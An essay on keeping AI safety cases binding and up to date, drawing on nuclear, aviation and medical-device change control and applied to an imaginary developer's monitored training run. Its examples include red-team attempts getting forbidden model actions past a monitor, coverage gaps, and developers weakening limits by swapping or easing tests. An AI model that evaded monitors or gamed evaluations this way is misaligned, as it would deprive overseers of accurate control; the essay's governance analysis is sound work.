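Many sceptics would accept a safety case written with more attention to faults. Tim Kelly, a safety-case researcher at the University of York, has pointed out that writing a safety case and challenging one take different skills, and organisations too often lack the second. A company can assign someone to argue against the safety case, as OpenAI's guidelines now require. This would be more useful if whoever approves the activity received the dissent, along with any objections the safety case's author couldn't answer.

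Length is easier to fix. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be succinct, and Cullen thought they could say where to find the details. A reader is more likely to notice an unassessed fire hazard in a short document than in a long one. However, a short document also contains fewer statements that a regulator can enforce, so the company and the regulator have to agree on whether the detailed records behind it are also binding.

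Kelly and his colleague John McDermid recommended arguing that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe", and marking where more work is needed. This may help most with candour. If every safety case is expected to list unsolved problems, an engineer who adds one doesn't seem to have failed, and a reviewer should be suspicious of an empty list. A regulator could reinforce the habit by giving a company time to fix a fault it has disclosed and treating concealment much more harshly.

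Haddon-Cave also called for a culture in which staff report problems and question decisions, and managers treat people who admit mistakes fairly. A company can encourage this, but its promise not to punish awkward reports is hard for staff to trust, especially after a disputed dismissal like that of OpenAI's three safety researchers. Staff need someone outside the company who can investigate such a dispute and order a remedy. Even sceptics who would give the safety case no legal force therefore have a reason to want legal protection for the people who criticise it.

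## Which statements bind and how the record shows it

An employee who reports that her company has broken its safety case has to point to a statement in it that the company was obliged to follow. That can be hard when one paragraph mixes a limit, a test result and a plan for next year.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to sort such statements for decades. An operator writes thousands of pages to get and keep a licence for a power plant. The NRC ranks the statements in them, and each rank has its own rules for changes. The system has failed in public at least once, and AI developers can learn as much from that failure as from the system's design.

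### The current licensing basis

The NRC's name for everything a plant has to live up to is the "current licensing basis". The eCFR's *§ 54.3 Definitions*, in the online edition of the federal regulations, defines it as the NRC requirements that apply to a particular plant, together with the operator's written commitments for meeting them. The commitments count only if they are on the docket, the NRC's official file on the plant, and still in effect. The basis includes:

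- the NRC's rules and orders, and any exemptions from them
- the conditions of the plant's licence
- the technical specifications, a part of the licence that sets operating limits, such as which safety equipment must be working while the reactor runs
- the design information in the latest safety analysis report, in which the operator describes the plant and analyses how it would cope with accidents
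- commitments the operator has made in letters, for example when answering an NRC bulletin or reporting an incident

The safety analysis report is the closest of these to a safety case. The licensing basis as a whole resembles an approved basis but is wider, because it also includes promises the NRC never relied on.

The definition comes from the licence renewal rules and was in force in mid-July 2026. The NRC proposed a broad rewrite of its reactor licensing rules that month, so the details may change.

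In a notice to operators, the NRC (2000) sorted the licensing basis into three ranks.

| Rank | What belongs there | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations | Rules, orders, licence conditions, technical specifications | Only with the NRC's prior approval |
| Documents the rules require | The safety analysis report, and plans for quality assurance, security and emergencies | The operator can make a change alone if it passes a test in the regulations. Otherwise it needs prior approval |
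| Regulatory commitments | Specific promises in letters to the NRC | The operator follows its own procedure and tells the NRC about some changes |

The NRC (1998) had explained two years earlier that the information least important to risk gets the most flexible procedure, so that the regulator can spend its time on the rest.

### Millstone

Northeast Utilities ran the Millstone nuclear station in Connecticut. When it refuelled a reactor, it moved fuel into a cooled pool of water. For Unit 1, the safety analysis report and an earlier licence amendment rested on assumptions about how much of the core would go into the pool. The company had been moving the whole core, and in October 1993 it reported to the NRC that this was outside the plant's design basis.

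NRC inspectors followed this up in several reports between April 1994 and September 1995. In July 1995 Northeast Utilities asked for permission to make full offloading its normal practice, and in August the NRC received a petition to refuse the request. The NRC approved it on 9 November and added a licence condition that allowed full offloading under the controls the company had proposed and required the company to update its safety analysis report to match.

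The company therefore kept its practice and changed its documents. The decision had some justification, since most American operators moved the whole core and the NRC thought that doing so could benefit safety. The NRC's survey of the country's 110 plants found 15, at nine sites, that might also have departed from their licence commitments by moving all the fuel. A mismatch like this can be resolved by changing either the practice or the documents, as long as somebody first analyses what the plant actually does.

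Northeast Utilities investigated the problems with its documents and found that its safety analysis report contained errors and omissions, and that staff didn't fully understand how the licensing and design documents fitted together. Its procedure for keeping the report accurate would have failed even if everyone had followed it exactly.

The NRC's *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2* (1997) described the same problem beyond one company, with many discrepancies in the licensing documents of a number of plants. Most had little significance for safety, which supports sceptics who think regulators worry too much about paperwork. But at Northeast Utilities' plants, inspectors also found significant engineering problems. An outdated statement is usually harmless, but an operator that lets many of them build up can't easily tell which ones are harmful.

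The NRC responded in several ways:

- It sent every operator a formal demand to explain how it kept its plant consistent with the design basis.
- It told inspectors to read the relevant parts of the safety analysis report before each inspection and check them against the plant.
- It began special design inspections, with engineers from outside firms on the teams, and budgeted for 12 a year.

Millstone got much closer attention. Before Unit 3 could restart, an engineering firm chosen by the company and approved by the NRC examined the design and licensing documents of 15 of the 88 systems in scope. It also checked the critical features of 22 systems needed in an accident and reviewed the company's procedures for making changes. Unit 1 never restarted, and for Unit 2 the NRC planned a team inspection of how well the company found and fixed its own problems.

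The NRC did not require every operator to compile its licensing basis in one place. Its staff had proposed this in 1990 for operators renewing their licences, but the industry objected that all the documents were already on file. No operator came forward when the NRC asked for volunteers to try the idea. The staff advised against a requirement after auditing 14 plants. Yet the Millstone review found that operators and the NRC's own staff had trouble locating documents in those files. An AI developer could avoid this problem with little effort by keeping a register of its binding statements from the first version of its safety case.

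### Promises in letters

The Millstone review also found that NRC staff had approved some activities by relying on information in documents that operators could change without regulatory control. The main concern was regulatory commitments, the lowest rank. In 1998 the NRC audited how eight plants managed their commitments. It found no major shortcomings but wanted better guidance, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's policy organisation.

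In 2000 the NRC endorsed the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for Managing NRC Commitment Changes* (NEI 99-04, 1999). The guidelines define a regulatory commitment as "an explicit statement to take a specific action" that an operator has agreed to or volunteered and has submitted in writing on the docket, so a remark to an inspector doesn't count. Under the guidelines, operators should let only designated people make commitments, and their letters should separate commitments from descriptions and voluntary improvements.

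An operator that wants to change a commitment works through five questions.

1. Do the regulations already have a procedure for this change? If the commitment is part of the safety analysis report or one of the required plans, the operator has to use that procedure.
2. Is the change significant for safety? If it could impair safety equipment, the operator asks whether it would make a known accident significantly more likely or more serious, make a new kind of accident possible, or significantly reduce a safety margin. After any "yes", the operator drops the change or takes it to the NRC.
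3. Did the operator promise to restore compliance with an obligation? If so, it has to justify any new date and tell the NRC before the old one passes.
4. Did the NRC rely on the commitment? If the operator has already carried it out, it can make the change and report it in a periodic summary. Otherwise it should notify the NRC before the promised completion date.
5. Did the operator make the commitment to stop a problem from recurring? If the commitment is still needed for that, the operator reports the change in the summary. If not, it needn't tell the NRC.

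NEI 99-04 says one or two sentences of justification should be enough for most answers. If the operator doesn't have to notify the NRC of a change, it should keep the completed form for the life of the plant.

The procedure also makes it easier to drop commitments that are no longer useful. The Institute reported that operators had sometimes hesitated to change a commitment, even when safety justified it, because they feared the NRC's reaction or the paperwork. It suggested including a "sunset clause" in some commitments, which sets a period for testing whether they work. Karnofsky's case for letting AI developers revise their promises rests on a similar concern.

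The most useful question for AI is whether the regulator relied on a commitment, but NEI 99-04 gives such commitments weak protection. The operator can drop one if it judges that the change is insignificant for safety, and mention it later in a summary.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Management of Licensee Commitments* (2011) found confusion about commitments among the people managing them. Commitments are not legally binding, and some NRC staff called them a "gentleman's agreement". If an operator breaks one, the NRC can issue a Notice of Deviation to request an explanation and a plan to correct the problem, but staff said the agency had issued none for a broken commitment since 2007. Even so, about a quarter of the 33 people asked, who came from the NRC, the industry and public interest groups, thought the NRC could enforce commitments.

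Auditors also asked 30 NRC staff whether a regulatory decision could rest on a commitment, and 73% said no. But some staff said they wouldn't have approved a particular request without one. The NRC had no system for tracking commitments, so the managers responsible for a plant couldn't produce a complete list of its commitments. Estimates collected by the auditors ranged from three to ten commitments per plant each year, which would total 120 to 400 over a 40-year licence.

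Some staff had found a good solution. When they approved a request, they required the operator to put the commitment into its safety analysis report, where the stricter rules for changes applied. More than 40% of the colleagues auditors asked about this method neither used it nor knew of a branch that did.

### Five statements from an imaginary developer

Suppose an AI developer writes a safety case for training a model that can run code and use other software tools. A monitoring system watches the model and alerts staff if it attempts a forbidden action. The safety case contains these statements:

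- The model has no live internet access during training.
- The monitor covers at least 99% of sessions in which the model uses tools.
- If nobody answers an urgent alert within 30 minutes, the run pauses.
- In 200 staged attempts, testers got a forbidden action past the monitor four times, a rate of 2% against a limit of 5%.
- The company intends to double its red team.

The nuclear ranking suggests how to treat each of them.

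| Statement | What it is | How the developer could change it |
|---|---|---|
| No live internet access | Limit | With the approver's consent beforehand |
| At least 99% of sessions monitored | Limit | The same |
| Pause after 30 minutes | Procedure | Alone if screening finds no loss of safety, otherwise with consent |
| Four successes in 200 attempts | Evidence for the claim that the monitor meets the 5% limit | By adding a new result and keeping the old one. The 5% itself is a limit |
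| Double the red team | Aspiration | Freely, as long as no claim depends on it |

The approver could be a regulator or the developer's own board, so a company can use the ranking and still keep control of its safety case. A law like SB 53 doesn't sort the statements in a company's framework, so unless the developer has labelled them, a court may have to decide whether "intends to double" is a promise.

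The limits should not be the only binding statements, even though they are short and easy to check. If they were, the developer in this example could change the 30-minute pause to 24 hours. The monitor would still cover 99% of sessions and miss few attacks, but a dangerous run could continue all day while an alert went unread.

The methods of measurement also have to be binding, because otherwise the developer could weaken the limits without changing the numbers. It could meet the 5% limit by giving its testers less time or easier targets. The 99% limit depends on how staff count sessions. If one research team accounts for 0.8% of sessions, the developer could leave that team's work unmonitored and stay within the limit, even if the team's experiments were the riskiest.

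A test result can't bind in the same way, since nobody can promise that four attempts out of 200 will succeed next time. The developer can owe an accurate record, so it should report the result truthfully, say which version of the monitor it tested, and add any later result that conflicts with it. If the monitor's true failure rate were 5% and the attempts were independent, testers would still see four or fewer successes in 200 attempts about 2.6% of the time. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below the 5% limit, but weaker evidence than comparing 2% with 5% suggests, and it covers only the kinds of attack the testers tried.

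A developer's plan to double its red team shouldn't support any claim about present safety. If a reviewer would refuse the safety case without the plan, the developer has to turn it into a commitment by stating how many people the team will have and by what date.

If every statement were equally binding, the developer would need consent to shorten the pause from 30 minutes to ten, and its lawyers would want vaguer wording in the next version. The middle rank is the best solution because it lets engineers improve a procedure without waiting for permission, but requires them to record the change and show that it doesn't make the system less safe.

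### What a version record needs

The NRC's guidance on electronic submissions requires operators to say which part of a document they have changed and roughly how. The *Millstone Power Station Unit 1 Defueled Safety Analysis Report*, written for the closed reactor, meets this requirement with a table at the front that lists the document number, date, section and a summary of the change for each revision.

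An AI developer needs a fuller record, because the model and its safeguards can both change during a single training run. Suppose the imaginary developer replaces version 2.1 of its monitor with version 2.2. The entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.4 of the safety case, replacing 1.3 |
| Effective date | 3 March, 09:00 UTC |
| Model and safeguards covered | Model M7 from that time on, monitor 2.2, sandbox 5.0 |
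| Owner | Head of the training run |
| Approver | Chief scientist |
| Reason for the change | Monitor 2.2 raises fewer false alarms |
| Superseded text | All sentences about monitor 2.1, kept in full |
| Open deviations | Coverage of 97% until 6 March because of a fault on one cluster, with staff reviewing the unmonitored sessions |
| Evidence | Test report 12 and its raw logs, linked to the claim that the monitor misses no more than 5% of attacks |
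| Storage | Write-once copy, with a hash lodged outside the company |

Most of these fields prevent a specific dispute later. Without an effective time, nobody can tell which promises applied to an incident at noon on 3 March. If the record omits the monitor's version, a developer could defend a new monitor with the old one's test results. If the developer deletes superseded text, an investigator can't tell whether it met the standard it had at the time. A changelog like the EU Code's isn't enough, because a safety case also needs the links to models and evidence.

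The entry for deviations keeps a temporary fault from being accepted as permanent. Monitoring at 97% is below the limit, and if the fault lasts until April, the entry shows that the deviation has expired. It doesn't settle who may grant a deviation, which matters because a company that can repeatedly excuse itself from any limit for a few days isn't really bound by its limits.

A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Identical files produce the same hash, but changing a single comma produces a different one. A developer can include the hash of each entry in the next entry, so that altering an old one breaks the chain. Staff who control the whole record could still rewrite the chain from that point on, so somebody outside the company needs a copy of the latest hash. This protects the record from later tampering, but not from entries that were false when they were written.

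### Tracing a change through the argument

The developer also has to find which of its claims depended on the old monitor. In a long text this is slow, and people miss things. Safety engineers often draw the argument as a diagram instead, most commonly in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly helped to develop.

In GSN, a rectangle contains a claim, which the notation calls a goal. A parallelogram contains the strategy for breaking a claim into smaller ones, and a circle contains a piece of evidence. A box with rounded ends gives context, such as the version of the model. Arrows lead from each claim down to whatever supports it. Part of the imaginary case, written as an outline, would look like this:

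- **Claim:** The training run is very unlikely to cause serious harm outside the company.
  - **Claim:** The model can't reach outside systems.
    - **Evidence:** Network settings and the results of escape tests on sandbox 5.0.
  - **Claim:** Staff would stop a forbidden action in time.
    - **Claim:** The monitor covers at least 99% of sessions with tools.
      - **Evidence:** Session logs.
    - **Claim:** The monitor misses no more than 5% of attacks.
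      - **Evidence:** Four successes in 200 attempts.
      - **Context:** Monitor 2.1.
    - **Claim:** The run pauses if nobody answers an alert within 30 minutes.
      - **Evidence:** Results of pause drills.

To trace a change, an engineer starts at the item that changed and follows the arrows backwards to the top. Replacing monitor 2.1 means the 200 attempts no longer support the 5% claim. That puts in doubt the claim that staff would stop a forbidden action in time, and then the claim about the whole run. Staff also need to check that the new monitor covers enough sessions and that its alerts still trigger the pause. On this diagram, they don't need to recheck the claim about outside systems.

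Suppose testers repeat the 200 attempts with monitor 2.2 and succeed nine times. The rate is 4.5%, which is still within the developer's limit, so a reviewer who checked only the limits would see no problem. With the diagram, the reviewer can see that the top claim depends on a success rate that has more than doubled, and can ask whether the claim still holds.

A GSN diagram shows only the connections that someone drew. If the sandbox and the monitor run on the same servers, one fault could disable both, and the outline above wouldn't show it. Northeast Utilities had this kind of trouble when its staff didn't understand how their documents were related. An engineer also has to judge whether a weakened claim is still good enough, because a diagram can't show that.

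Other industries make tracing compulsory. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite DO-178C, the aviation software standard, which requires documentation and traceability throughout a program's life. They argue that such requirements helped aviation innovate by reducing uncertainty about liability, and they want AI developers to document their safety decisions as thoroughly. An AI developer can trace its tests and safeguards this way, but it can't trace a model's behaviour to particular lines of code, because the behaviour comes from training.

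### What outside archives catch

When a company publishes its safety documents, outsiders can keep their own record of changes. ConductAtlas, an online archive, regularly saves and compares copies of technology companies' policies. In June 2026 it reported four changes to OpenAI's privacy policy in one week that few users would have noticed by rereading the page, including the removal of controls over personalised advertising.

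The archive also tracks OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) records a change detected on 10 September and gives the time and hash of the captures before and after it. A reader can place the change within about 24 hours, although the archive's "effective date" is only the date of detection. The change was trivial, since it only removed a loading indicator and reformatted the page title.

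Six days earlier the archive had recorded another change to the same framework, but that change never happened. In October ConductAtlas improved the software that extracts text from web pages, reran it on both captures and found identical text. The old software had apparently included page elements, such as navigation links or typographic variations, as part of the document. ConductAtlas' *This record has been withdrawn* (2026) explains the error and clarifies that it was not a finding about OpenAI.

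The false record stood for 34 days, longer than a developer has under SB 53 to justify a material change, so a critic who trusted the record could have accused OpenAI of missing the deadline. ConductAtlas handled the mistake well by keeping the entry, giving the dates and the cause, and assigning the correction its own number. Developers could treat errors in their safety cases the same way. They could also make false alarms much rarer by publishing each version as a plain file with a version number and a hash, so that nobody has to reconstruct the text from a web page.

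An outside archive is most useful when a company changes a public promise without announcing it, as Greenblatt's complaint about Anthropic showed. It can't reveal a change to an internal safety case, or show that someone has switched off a monitor if the published text stays the same.

### Tying the public version to the full one

Developers have good reasons to keep parts of a safety case secret. For example, a description of how testers got past the monitor would help an attacker do the same. But when a company publishes a safety case with parts withheld, readers need some assurance that it won't rewrite those parts after an accident.

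Nuclear operators handle confidential material by giving the regulator both a public and a confidential version. In *Spent Fuel Pool Rerack*, a request to change the technical specifications of Millstone Unit 3, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company asked the NRC to withhold one report from the public because it described proprietary methods. The public letter lists the report by name as an attachment, so readers know that it exists and that the NRC has it, even though they can't read it.

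SB 53 lets the developer keep the full version. If the developer published a hash of it beside the redacted version, an investigator who later obtained the full version could recompute the hash and confirm that nobody had altered the document since publication.

When the gaps are small, an outsider may be able to use the hash to work out what is missing. If it is only a percentage, they can try every plausible number, calculate the hash each time and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the full version before calculating the hash, and keeping that string secret. It can also hash each section separately, with a different random string for each, so it can later show an investigator one section and prove it is original without revealing the rest.

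A matching hash doesn't prove that the redactions were fair. Someone with access to both versions still has to check that the visible text is the same and that each gap hides what its label describes. Numbering the gaps and giving a reason for each makes this check quicker. The company should also state that the full version is binding if the two differ.

Limits should rarely need redacting. If the developer hid the 5% figure, it could raise the limit to 8% without any outsider knowing. It can publish the limit and still keep the testers' methods secret.

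## Which changes need review before they take effect

A developer that limits missed attacks to 5% still has to decide whether each software update needs review before it takes effect. During a long training run, engineers keep adjusting the monitor, the sandbox and the model itself. If they make five changes a day and a single reviewer needs a day for each, the backlog grows by four changes a day until the run stops or staff find a way around the review. But if nobody reviews changes, the system running in June may no longer be the one approved in March.

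Regulators in other industries review some changes and leave the rest to the operator. They differ on which changes to review, and some of their mistakes have been expensive or fatal.

### Eight questions for a nuclear operator

An American nuclear operator may change its plant without asking the NRC if the change passes the test in the regulation 10 CFR 50.59. The eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* gives the text in force in July 2026. The operator applies the regulation in four steps.

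1. It asks whether the proposal counts as a change. It does if it affects what a piece of equipment is designed to do, how staff control it, or an analysis showing that it works. Tests and experiments outside the safety analysis report go through the remaining steps too.
2. It asks whether the technical specifications would have to change. If so, it needs a licence amendment.
3. It asks whether the proposal meets any of eight criteria. One "yes" is enough to require an amendment before the change takes effect.
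4. If every answer is "no", it can go ahead. It must write down its reasons, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends.

The criteria are fairly easy to apply to the imaginary developer from the previous section, which trains a model that can run code and use other software tools.

| The change would… | Example at the AI developer |
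|---|---|
| Make a known accident more than minimally more frequent | The model attempts more forbidden actions |
| Make important equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction | The monitor crashes more often |
| Make a known accident more than minimally worse | The model gets passwords for more systems |
| Make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally worse | A failed monitor takes longer to restart |
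| Make a new type of accident possible | The model gains a tool for sending payments |
| Make important equipment able to malfunction with a new result | A broken monitor approves everything, when the old one paused the run |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | The developer raises the 5% limit |
| Depart from the method of evaluation in the safety analysis report | The developer replaces the test that produced the miss rate |

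The NRC adopted these criteria in 1999 because operators had applied the older ones inconsistently, according to its July 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The criteria let an operator make a change that slightly increases a risk, which saves the NRC from reviewing many trivial changes. But the operator applies the criteria itself, using its own predictions of what the change will do.

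### San Onofre

In 2009 and 2010, Southern California Edison began replacing the steam generators at its San Onofre nuclear plant. In these heat exchangers, hot, radioactive water flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the clean water around them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved some related changes to the plant's technical specifications. But Edison used a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, to install the new generators without NRC approval of their design, as World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* reported.

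One of the generators leaked in 2012, a year after it was installed. Tubes in both units had worn prematurely, and the NRC later blamed vibration caused by changes to the design. Edison told the NRC in June 2013 that it had shut both units permanently.

During the design work, Mitsubishi, the supplier, used a computer model called FIT-III to predict how water and steam would flow around the tubes. The NRC (2013) found that Edison's staff had questioned the model's results many times but eventually accepted the design. Mitsubishi's own consultants also raised concerns, not all of which the company rigorously evaluated.

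The NRC's inspector general examined the agency's oversight in *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014). According to Utility Dive's summary, the report found that more rigorous oversight might have prevented the problem. A former NRC official told the investigators that a licence amendment review might have exposed the flaw. But the NRC's reviewers could have missed it too, because nobody had seen this kind of rapid wear in such generators before. The agency drew up 17 follow-up actions, and the NRC's *Continuing to Learn the Lessons of San Onofre* (2015) mentions clearer guidance on the regulation and more training for NRC staff.

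The answers to the eight questions depend on a prediction, and if that prediction comes from the same faulty model that produced the design, an operator can honestly answer "no" to all of them. The operator's own engineers gave a better warning than the form did. AI developers could add a ninth question about whether anyone qualified has raised an objection that nobody has resolved. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, someone already writes a dissent before a training run, and writing a short one for each large change would take little work.

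### Grading by the worst outcome

According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. Every British nuclear site licence now carries a standard set of conditions. Condition 22 requires the operator to classify each modification by its significance for safety and, where appropriate, to divide it into stages. The regulator can specify that certain modifications may not start, or move to the next stage, without its consent.

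British nuclear operators usually grade a modification by how bad the consequences could be if it were designed or carried out badly. A small repair gets an internal check, while a modification that could cause a large release of radiation gets independent review and may go to the regulator. An operator using this method would have graded San Onofre's replacement generators by the harm a badly designed one could cause, even though its computer model predicted no problem.

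This is a better starting point for AI, because developers are poor at predicting how a change will affect a model but can often say which safeguard matters most. But almost any change can look serious if one imagines a bad enough outcome. The developer would need a rule about which failures are credible, or every change would end up in the top grade.

Britain's offshore regulations require the regulator's acceptance for "material" revisions to a safety case. They don't define "material", but official guidance treats a change as material if it alters the basis on which the regulator accepted the case. This definition is sensible, though an operator can apply it only if the record shows what the regulator relied on.

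British operators also have to review safety cases even when they have changed nothing. An offshore operator must do a thorough review at least every five years, and nuclear operators normally do one about every ten. These reviews can account for ageing equipment, new knowledge and the combined effect of many small modifications. Ten years is far too long for AI, but the three to six months between Anthropic's risk reports would be reasonable.

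### Approving changes in advance

A company that sells AI software for medical use wants to retrain it as new data arrives. If each retraining needed a fresh application, the company would probably update it rarely. In December 2022 Congress therefore allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug and device regulator, to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The FDA's guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices asks for three parts:

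- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests a new version must pass and how the update reaches users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another

Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke on brain scans, and its maker expects hospitals to buy new scanners. The plan could let the maker retrain the program on images from the new scanners and release the new version to hospitals without another application, but only if that version still finds at least 95% of strokes in test images that the engineers haven't used for training. A change outside the plan, such as looking for tumours as well, goes through the ordinary rules and would probably need a new application.

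A plan of this kind would suit routine work at an AI developer. For example, the approver could agree in advance that engineers may retrain the monitor on new attacks whenever the new version catches at least as many attacks as the old one on a fixed test. The engineers wouldn't have to wait for each approval, and the approver would set the passing mark before anyone had a result to defend.

But a plan only works for changes that people can foresee, and the FDA expects the device to keep its intended use. Unlike a stroke program, which has one use, a frontier model has thousands, and further training can give it an ability nobody planned for. A developer could reasonably get advance approval for changes to its safeguards, but advance approval for training a more capable model would be much harder to justify.

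### Major and minor changes to aircraft

American aviation rules class a change to an approved design as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects whether the aircraft is fit to fly, and as major otherwise. The manufacturer can approve a minor change by a method the FAA has accepted. For a major change, it must supply evidence and get the FAA's approval, although FAA-authorised employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking.

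The 737 MAX exposed a gap in the process. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down in certain conditions by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing designed the original version for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees only when the aircraft was both at a steep angle to the airflow and under high g-force.

In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. It dropped the g-force condition and raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original figure. A single faulty angle sensor could now trigger the software, which could activate again after the pilots corrected it. The safety assessment Boeing had given the FAA still described the smaller movement.

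The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents to the FAA detailing the change to MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

Boeing made this change before the FAA had approved the aircraft, so a rule about changes to approved designs would have applied too late. An AI developer should therefore start change control when it submits a safety case for review, without waiting for approval. It also has to make sure that the people who relied on the old figure learn of the change, even if it has already told someone at the regulator.

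### The MD-11 bearing

On 4 November 2025, the left engine of a UPS MD-11 cargo plane came off shortly after take-off, and the plane crashed. Investigators have so far traced the separation to a failed bearing in the structure that attached the engine to the wing. A safety engineer who has worked at Boeing described the part's history in a guest post for AVweb.

The plane's makers had classified the bearing as secondary structure, meaning its failure wouldn't be catastrophic. Secondary parts get less frequent inspections than principal ones. Between 2002 and 2009, operators reported five fractures of these bearings, after between 6,058 and 13,650 flights. The inspection interval was 19,900 flights, so all five broke within about the first two-thirds of it.

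Boeing, which had taken over responsibility for the MD-11, wrote to operators in 2011 that the bearing posed no safety-of-flight concern. In 2015 it asked the FAA to extend the interval to 29,260 flights. The FAA agreed, and the bearing never moved to the stricter class. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, said at a hearing that "seemingly no one looked at these in-service failures".

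The investigation isn't finished, so it is too early to say that a different classification would have prevented the crash. But the classification affected how closely people examined the request. AVweb's author thinks they hesitated less because the part was officially secondary. The fractures were enough to cast doubt on the bearing's classification, without anyone having to alter the bearing.

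A developer's ranking of its safeguards can go out of date in the same way. If it ranks a log server as minor and the server then fails three times during incidents, the developer should have to reconsider that ranking before approving another change to the server.

### What could void an AI safety case

Each of these changes could undermine an argument that was sound when the developer made it. The last column gives one way the imaginary developer might treat each change.

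| Change | What it may undermine | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Every test of the old model's abilities and behaviour | Consent, unless the training stays within an agreed plan |
| New tools | The claim that the model can't reach outside systems | Consent |
| New monitor | The miss rate, the coverage and the automatic pause | The developer alone, if the same tests show no loss |
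| More computation per task | Ability tests in which the model had less time to work | New tests above an agreed amount |
| Wider access | Assumptions about who uses the model and how often they attack it | Consent for each larger group |
| A newly found flaw | Every claim that assumed the flaw didn't exist | Contain it first, then review the case |

An increase in the computation a model uses is easy to overlook because the model's weights stay the same. A model that fails at a hacking task in ten minutes might succeed in ten hours, or on the fiftieth attempt. The safety case should therefore give the amount of computation used in each test, and the developer should treat a large increase over that amount as a change to the system.

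Wider access can turn a rare failure into a common one. If one session in 100,000 gets past every safeguard, a team that runs 1,000 sessions a month should expect a failure about once every eight years. A service that runs ten million sessions a month should expect 100 failures a month, even though the safeguards work equally well in both cases.

### Safety cases that update with the system

Tracing a change through the argument by hand takes time. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposed software that highlights some of the parts a change affects. *ACCESS* (2024) cited research showing that engineers still did most of this work manually, sometimes with no record of which evidence supported which claim.

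In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (December 2024), Cârlan and colleagues proposed a partly automated method for keeping safety cases up to date, using two ideas from self-driving cars. Engineers write the argument in a form that software can check for consistency, and they attach measurements with thresholds, called safety performance indicators, to its claims. When a measurement crosses its threshold or part of the system changes, the software flags the claims that people need to review. People still revise the argument themselves. The team demonstrated the method on a safety case about a model's hacking abilities.

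The imaginary developer could stage attacks each week and use the miss rate as an indicator for the claim that the monitor misses no more than 5% of attacks. If the rate reached 5.5%, the software would mark that claim and the claims above it as doubtful.

Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) developed a similar method for an emergency brake on a driverless factory vehicle in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*. They label the parts of the argument and turn each piece of evidence into a number or a logical formula, so that an engineer can run a search for any evidence invalidated by a change. This works well for a brake, whose job is known, but evidence that a model isn't hiding its abilities is much harder to turn into a formula.

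*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a pattern for systems that change through retraining, new data, new tools or new supporting software. The developer defines the scope of each version of the claims, compares the new system with the previous one and keeps a way to revert.

Dynamic safety cases are a good answer to critics who assume that developers write a safety case and then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues say this assumption misreads established practice.

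If a safety case updates itself whenever the system changes, it will always match the system, and nobody can find the developer in breach of it. The developer should keep an unchanged copy of the approved version alongside the live one, and the software should report every difference between them.

### Three changes at the imaginary developer

Suppose the developer now uses a monitor that catches 96 of 100 staged attacks, so it misses 4%. The approved limit is still 5%.

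An engineer proposes a monitor that costs half as much as the current one and catches 93 of the same 100 attacks. The share of attacks missed would rise from 4% to 7%, which is over the limit, so the developer needs consent to switch.

The engineer could rightly object that 100 attacks is a small test. If the cheaper monitor's real miss rate were exactly 5%, and the attacks were independent, it would still miss seven or more about 23% of the time. But the developer has to show that the monitor meets the limit, and an inconclusive result doesn't show that. The developer should run more attacks before switching.

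The engineer might also offer to spend the savings on monitoring every session instead of 99% of them. If attacks are spread evenly across sessions, the current monitor catches 96% of attacks in the 99% of sessions it covers, or about 95% of all attacks. The cheaper monitor would catch 93%, so the run would still be less safe. A reviewer might allow the cheaper monitor for sessions where the model has no dangerous tools, but that would be a new condition and should go into the approved basis.

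The developer retrains its model, and on the old test the retrained model gets a forbidden action past the monitor in 14 of 200 attempts (7%). On a test the developer has just written, it succeeds in eight of 200 (4%). The developer reports the 4% and says it is within the limit.

NRC staff concluded in 1997 that an operator judging a change must analyse the plant before and after it with the same valid method, rather than compare results from two different methods. Under the eighth criterion, the operator may alter a method only if the results stay essentially the same or become more cautious, and may switch to another method only if the NRC has approved that method for the purpose. One comment on the draft guidance, recorded by the NRC, gave the example of running a calculation on a different computer and getting answers within 1% of each other.

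Switching to a test that lowers the retrained model's success rate from 7% to 4% is clearly neither an equivalent change nor a more cautious one. The developer should also run the old model on the new test. Suppose it succeeds in four of 200 attempts, or 2%. Retraining then raised the rate from 4% to 7% on the old test and from 2% to 4% on the new one, so the model got worse on both. Both models also have lower rates on the new test, so a 5% limit on it is looser than the limit the approver accepted.

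The developer may still have a good reason to replace the test, for example if models have learned to recognise it. The developer should propose the replacement separately, before it knows how the next model scores, and ask the approver to set a limit for the new test.

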